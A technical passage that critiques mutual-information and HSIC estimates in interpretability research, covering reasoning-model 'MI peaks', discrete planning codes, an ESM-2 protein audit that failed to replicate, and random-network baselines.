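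Suppose the method gives 0.04 ± 0.01 nats for two latents, the same mutual information as a Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.28. The estimate is four standard errors above zero, but that figure understates the evidence, because estimates scatter much less when the variables are independent. By the rule for weak dependence, a relative error of a quarter means that N times I is about 32, so 2NÎ is about 64, compared with a 5% threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. A mixture with several components would have a higher threshold, because it can fit more chance patterns than a single Gaussian, and a permutation test would give the right one. Even so, the dependence would almost certainly be real, but it would be weak enough that the researcher could reasonably describe the latents as nearly separate.

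The divergence penalized in training provides another check. Its average, before multiplying by β, is an upper limit on the information that a latent sampled from its encoder's distribution carries about the input. It therefore also limits the latent's mutual information with any label, physical quantity or other latent. If the divergence averages 0.005 nats, a mutual information estimate of 0.04 nats must be too high.

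As with any bootstrap, the error bar leaves out the differences that would appear if the researchers trained the autoencoder again.

### Comparing discrete codes

To study how far ahead language models plan, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use a network that gives each block of activations a code. The network converts the block into a vector and replaces that vector with the nearest of K stored vectors, whose index becomes the code.

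The planning horizon reportedly depends on the task. When a task requires looking ahead, the activations before the first output token contain information about later tokens. When the text's structure is local, they contain information mostly about the next token. The activations also contain information about correct answers that the model did not give.

Coding cannot increase mutual information, so a real dependence between codes implies one between the original activations. Activations can still be dependent when their codes are not, because the codes may omit the relevant detail. The largest possible value is ln K, which depends on the researchers' choice of K. Because of these limits, the researchers report only ratios to the largest estimate.

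Bias can still distort these ratios. With 50 codes for each block and 10,000 pairs, bias adds an average of 49² / 20,000, or about 0.12 nats, to each estimate. If the true mutual information is 1 nat for the next token and 0.01 nats for a distant one, the estimates would be about 1.12 and 0.13. The distant token would have a relative value of 12% instead of 1%, and a model with almost no long-range dependence would appear to look ahead. The paper's bias-corrected estimator addresses this problem. The training loss also favors using all the codes, which should help keep the bias similar across comparisons.

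A real dependence between earlier and later activations can also arise without any planning. If some texts are in French and others in English, both sets of activations will reflect the language. Later activations also depend directly on earlier ones through attention. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Their evidence is stronger for trends within each experiment, such as a longer horizon for one task than for another, than for absolute claims about how much a model plans.

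### What the "MI peaks" scores measure

Qian and colleagues studied six reasoning models, QwQ-32B and five distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At each step of a model's reasoning, they compared its last-layer activation with the same model's activation when it reads the correct answer. In the conference version, they specify that this answer includes the worked solution as well as the final result. A high score might therefore partly reflect similarity to how people write mathematics.

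A single problem has one correct answer, so the answer has zero entropy and its mutual information with any other variable is zero. Estimating mutual information at the tenth step, for example, would require pairing the tenth activation from each of many problems with the answer to that problem. But the study plots a separate series of scores for each problem, so the scores cannot be averages over the 100 problems. The study uses the 100 problems only to average the statistics of the peaks.

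The score is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which the paper computes as

HSIC = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (n − 1)²

Here K_X is an n by n table of similarities between samples of X, and K_Y is the same for Y. Two samples at distance d have a similarity of exp(−d² / (2σ²)), where σ is the bandwidth. The matrix H subtracts row and column averages, and tr adds up the diagonal. The score is high if samples that are similar in X also tend to be similar in Y.

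The paper does not specify what the n samples are. They are most likely the coordinates of the two activation vectors, paired by position. A follow-up, *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026), uses the same implementation on 512 coordinates of the last-layer activation, which fits this reading but does not prove it. If this reading is right, each score measures how closely two vectors resemble each other and is unrelated to uncertainty about the answer across problems.

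The reported values do not fit the formula either. The similarities lie between 0 and 1, so the score cannot exceed 1, but the average for one model is 4.04. The calculation must include a step that the paper does not describe, such as rescaling.

### How many peaks chance would produce

The study defines a peak as a score above the upper quartile of the series by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. This is a standard rule for finding outliers, and random noise also produces outliers. In a series of 510 steps, normally distributed noise exceeds the limit about 1.8 times on average (0.35% of steps), and exponentially distributed noise, which has a longer right tail, exceeds it about 25 times (4.8%). The models in the study averaged from 2.6 to 24.5 peaks in series of about this length, so the number of peaks is no evidence of dependence.

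The words at the peaks are more interesting, because noise would not concentrate the peaks on "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". But those words could have distinctive activations for reasons unrelated to the answer. Recomputing the scores with the answer to a different problem would test this. If the same words peaked, the peaks would not be specific to the correct answer.

The paper also proves upper and lower bounds on the probability of a wrong answer. They depend on how much information all the activations together carry about the answer, across a distribution of problems. An activation adds to this total only if it carries information about the answer that earlier activations do not. A high score at one step could reflect information that earlier activations already carry, so even if the scores were mutual information, the bounds would not show that peaks make a correct answer more likely.

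### Why HSIC cannot replace mutual information

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that no function converts HSIC into mutual information when the bandwidths are fixed. The proof has three steps:

1. Take two pairs of dependent variables with different mutual information.
2. Multiply the second variable in each pair by a positive number a. This is invertible, so the mutual information stays the same. As a approaches zero, however, all values of the second variable look alike to the kernel, and HSIC falls continuously to zero.
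3. Choose a value of a for each pair so that both have the same HSIC. Their mutual information still differs, so HSIC alone cannot determine it.

For example, Gaussian pairs with correlations of 0.6 and 0.9 have 0.223 and 0.830 nats of mutual information. With unit variances and a bandwidth of 1, their HSIC values are about 0.017 and 0.051. Multiplying one variable of the second pair by 0.36 lowers that pair's HSIC to about 0.017, the same as the first pair's. Multiplying it by 0.3 instead lowers the HSIC to about 0.012, so the pair with nearly four times the mutual information has the lower HSIC.

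Activations differ in size between tokens and between models, so a peak in HSIC may come from a change in activation size. Qian and colleagues report average scores from 0.04 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 4.04 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Differences in activation size could easily produce this gap. They could also explain some of the increase in average score between the original models and their reasoning versions, since training can change the size of activations.

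HSIC is still useful for testing independence. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if the variables are independent, so it can serve as the statistic in a permutation test. Simai and colleagues themselves rely on this property when they use HSIC as a penalty to make a representation independent of an attribute such as gender. However, researchers cannot use it to show that one activation carries more information than another.

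### Sensitivity to the kernel bandwidth

Yauw and colleagues varied the bandwidth for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one peak.

| Type of problem | σ = 10 | σ = 25 | σ = 50 | σ = 100 | σ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 52 | 52 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 94 |
| Code | 89.5 | 91 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Logic | 41.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 60.5 |
| Common sense | 46.5 | 9.5 | 4 | 22 | 88 |

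In maths and code, the tokens at the peaks also changed with bandwidth, from mostly punctuation and spaces at 25 or less to mostly reasoning words such as "So" and "Let" at 100 or more. Qian and colleagues searched bandwidths between 50 and 400 but do not say what criterion they used to choose one. Their main observation, that peaks fall on reasoning words, therefore depends partly on a choice that readers cannot check.

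The peaks also varied from run to run. Yauw and colleagues used different random seeds to generate three answers to each of 200 maths problems. Among problems with peaks, the three runs shared on average only 9% to 28% of their peak tokens, depending on the model. The most consistent peak in each model was the token that opens its reasoning, such as "Okay". The model has written nothing before that token, so this peak can hardly mark a step in solving the problem.

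They nevertheless conclude that peaks indicate the quality of reasoning, because problems that a model solves genuinely have fewer and weaker peaks than those it solves by luck. This conclusion looks doubtful. They count a problem as genuinely solved only if all three answers are correct and the runs share at least one peak, which excludes every problem without peaks. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 106 of the 200 problems had no peaks in any run, and the model failed completely on only 12, so at least 94 of the 120 "lucky" problems must have had no peaks. If the peak counts come from these same runs, genuinely solved problems must usually have more peaks than lucky ones, and the paper probably has the direction of the effect wrong. They also tested more directly whether the stability of the peaks is related to correct answers, and found no significant relation in any of the three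 models.

### What the token-suppression experiments add

Qian and colleagues also ran an experiment that does not depend on what their scores mean. They stopped the model from writing certain words at the peaks by setting those words' probability to zero, and measured its accuracy on maths benchmarks. Accuracy fell substantially, but suppressing the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little effect.

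This is causal evidence that the words matter to the model's performance, and it would hold even if the HSIC scores were meaningless. The model sometimes produced substitutes for suppressed words, such as "But wait" for "Wait", which may explain why accuracy did not fall steadily as the researchers suppressed more words.

Words about as common as the forbidden ones would be a better control than random tokens. In a related experiment, the researchers used words including "So", "Let", "If", "To" and "I", which are very common in mathematical writing. A random token from a vocabulary of many thousands is usually rare, so forbidding it would change little. Forbidding tokens also changes what the model writes, so the experiment does not show whether the activations at those steps contain information about the answer.

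In another experiment, the researchers passed the activation through the same layer a second time whenever the model generated one of these words. One model's accuracy on the AIME24 competition problems rose by 20% relative to its original level. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the model gained at most five correct answers. At 50% accuracy, the standard error with 30 problems is about nine percentage points.

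### A finding that did not replicate

The audit by Rahimimovassagh and colleagues concerns ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. The effect of one mutation often depends on which other mutations are present, which is called epistasis. In their earlier study, they asked whether ESM-2 loses information about complex interactions between mutations as a sequence passes through its layers.

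The study used measurements of a protein fragment called GB1 with every combination of amino acids at four sites, apart from some missing values. Each set of 16 variants contains all combinations of the original amino acid and one chosen alternative at each site. The Walsh transform, a standard decomposition, divides the 16 measurements into an average and 15 components: four for single mutations, six for pairs, four for triples and one for all four mutations together. The study applied the same transform to the model's activations, then estimated the mutual information between the activations and the measurements for each component and layer, using a neural estimator of the type Belghazi and colleagues introduced.

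For each component, the researchers divided the last layer's estimate by the highest estimate at any layer. The average ratio was 0.107 lower for triples and quadruples than for single mutations and pairs, so the model seemed to retain about 11 percentage points less of its peak information about the larger groups. When they repeated the analysis with identical code, data and random seeds, the difference shrank from −0.107 to −0.017. Other reasonable ways of pairing the data for evaluation gave values from −0.011 to +0.015.

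The audit traced the instability to several causes. One is dividing by a maximum, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose the true value is 0.7 nats at each of 31 layers and the errors are independent. With a standard error of 0.10, the highest estimate averages about 0.91 nats, and the last layer appears to retain 77% of it. With a standard error of 0.15, the highest estimate averages about 1.01 nats, and the last layer appears to retain 69%. A noisier group of components would therefore seem to lose more information even if nothing changed across layers. In the audit, the original estimator was noisiest for the component that describes all four mutations.

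A second cause is the choice of mismatched pairs. The original evaluation created them by shifting one variable a fixed number of places along the list. When the researchers shuffled the list before shifting, the estimates from the same trained networks rose by 0.30 to 0.35 nats. Neighbouring entries in the original list may have been similar, which would have made the mismatched pairs too much like true ones. For all three estimators that the researchers checked, the original pairing gave values only about 70% to 74% as large as those from other pairings.

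The estimate can also depend on the computer used. For one component, layer and seed, the original run gave −0.064 nats and the replication gave +0.623. Rerunning the code on a machine with a V100 graphics processor reproduced the first value exactly, and a machine with an H100 reproduced the second. The two machines also differed in other ways, and this was only one case. Across all 1,395 cases, 23% of the repeated training runs stopped at the same step, and the estimates differed by 0.081 nats on average.

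A simpler statistic was much more stable. Using only the last layer, the researchers subtracted the average estimate for triples and quadruples from the average for single mutations and pairs. The original estimator and two variants gave positive differences for every seed, from 0.13 to 0.28 nats. InfoNCE gave differences of −0.116, 0.041 and 0.091 nats, so even the sign depended on the seed.

Linear regression, which involves no random training, showed a similar pattern. On test data, averaged over layers, ESM-2's activations explained 98% of the variance in the effects of single mutations and 82% for the four-way interaction. Measurement noise might account for some of this decline, since complex interactions are usually smaller and noise makes up a larger share of their measured values. The audit therefore supports the claim that the activations predict simple effects better than complex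 ones, but not the stronger original claim that the model loses information about complex interactions with depth.

### Stable estimates that miss a known signal

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues then tested three of the estimators on synthetic data with a known answer. They placed a standard normal variable E along one direction u in a space of 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions and added noise:

R = gEu + noise

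With unit noise, the true mutual information is ½ ln(1 + g²). At g = 1.5 this is 0.59 nats, but the estimates ranged from 0.07 to 0.19. At g = 1 the true value is 0.35 nats, and no estimate exceeded 0.06. The estimates were stable across seeds and correctly ranked the stronger signal above the weaker one, so checking only those two properties would not have revealed that the estimates were too low.

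When the researchers gave the network the true direction, reducing its input to one dimension, it recovered 93% to 99% of the information at g = 1.5. They point out that this both supplies the direction and shrinks the input, so the result does not explain why the other estimators failed.

A short calculation suggests that the sample was large enough to estimate the direction u. Multiplying each of the 7,352 training vectors by its value of E and averaging the results gives a vector with a signal of length 1.5 and, in 5,120 dimensions, noise of length √(5,120 / 7,352), or 0.83. This average points close enough to u to preserve about 0.50 of the 0.59 nats in new data. The neural estimators found less than 0.19 nats because they searched over far more complicated relationships.

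The audit ends with six checks for claims of this kind:

1. Estimate the dependence on deliberately mismatched data, and use the result as a minimum that a real estimate must exceed.
2. Check for shortcuts, such as a network that recognises which component it is looking at instead of learning how the activations relate to the measurements.
3. Measure how much the estimates vary across random seeds, repeated runs and ways of forming mismatched pairs.
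4. Repeat the analysis at least three times, with independent seeds and runs, before reporting a direction.
5. Evaluate the same trained network with at least two ways of forming mismatched pairs.
6. Report a direction only if it survives all the other checks.

This list omits the synthetic test, which the paper recommends elsewhere. The test belongs on the list because an estimator can pass all six checks and still miss most of the dependence. It should use the same dimension and sample size as the real data, and a signal about as strong as the one the researcher hopes to find.

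### Randomly initialised networks

An estimate can pass every statistical check and still be weak evidence of what a network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found that a dead fish appeared to respond to pictures of people. It warns that many interpretability methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. One example uses 300 sentences and a randomly initialised version of BERT, an early language model.

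With only 300 sentences, chance alone can produce a high estimate. Each BERT-base activation has 768 numbers, and in 768 dimensions a flat boundary can almost always divide 300 points into any two groups. A classifier could therefore fit labels assigned by tossing a coin, and the plug-in estimate of mutual information between its predictions and those labels on the same sentences would be close to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The dependence would disappear on new sentences. Held-out data or a permutation test can detect this kind of error.

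Neither of them would remove a dependence that is present in the input. A network with random weights scrambles its input but usually preserves most of the information in it. If a prompt contains "1998", a random network's activations will differ from those for a prompt without a year, and a probe can learn to recognise the difference and will then work on new prompts. The dependence is real, although the network has learned nothing about dates.

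Even in principle, the mutual information between a whole layer and a property of the text cannot distinguish a trained network from a random one if both are invertible. A network that computes a fixed function of the text cannot add information about the text's properties, and an invertible network loses none, so both networks' layers have exactly the same mutual information with every property. A probe may still do better on the trained network, because training has made the information easier to extract.

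A single feature discards most of the input, so training can change its mutual information with a property. But the statistics of text can make features look meaningful even in an untrained model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of trained and randomly initialized language models. An automated scoring system rated the features from the two kinds of model as similarly interpretable. A high score for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the language model learned the corresponding concept.

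In the running example, the researcher could create 19 language models with the same design but random weights. For each one, the researcher would train a sparse autoencoder, search it for the feature most related to the property, and estimate the mutual information on the same 400 prompts. If training the language model made no difference, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the trained model's feature had the highest estimate. The researcher must repeat the whole search for every random model, as for every shuffle in a permutation test.

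The protein study would also benefit from a comparison with a random network. Before the first layer of ESM-2, linear regression explained 48% of the variance in the effects of single mutations and essentially none of the variance in interactions. Later layers combine information from different sites, which makes interactions predictable. A random network would also combine the sites, and the same amino acids appear in both the training and the test data, so it might predict some of the interactions. The mismatched data in the audit rule out chance but not this explanation.

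### Information that a network encodes and information it uses

Even a dependence that arises through training may have no effect on the output. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which probes found information that the model did not use for its task. A feature might indicate whether a prompt mentions a date even though no later layer uses it. The mutual information between the feature and the mention of a date would be the same if later layers did use the feature.

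To find out whether the model uses a feature, a researcher can set the feature to zero, or replace its value with the value from another prompt, and measure how the output changes. In the running example, the researcher might switch off the feature on the 60 prompts where it fires and the property is present, and record the change in the probability of a correct statement about the date. Almost any change to a network's activations has some effect, so the researcher should also switch off other features that fire as often and as strongly, as controls. If the model uses the date feature, switching it off should have a larger effect than switching off the controls, and should affect statements about dates more than unrelated outputs. Guo and colleagues showed that associations poorly predict the results of such experiments.

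The design of the network sometimes makes the answer clearer. In the autoencoders of Piras and colleagues, the second network can reconstruct the input only from what the latents contain. A latent may still be related to a physical quantity only indirectly. For instance, if heavier haloes tend to have formed later, a latent that describes mass will also share information with formation time. Varying one latent at a time would show what it controls in the predicted profile.

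An intervention can also miss a feature that matters. If two features carry the same information, switching off one may have no effect because the network can still use the other. The researcher then has to switch off both at once, which is difficult without knowing which features overlap.

A feature with weak dependence can still be important. A feature that fires on one prompt in 1,000 has an entropy of 0.0079 nats, so its mutual information with any property cannot exceed that value, which is only slightly more than the 0.0067 nats in the running example. Yet the feature could completely determine the output on the prompts where it fires.
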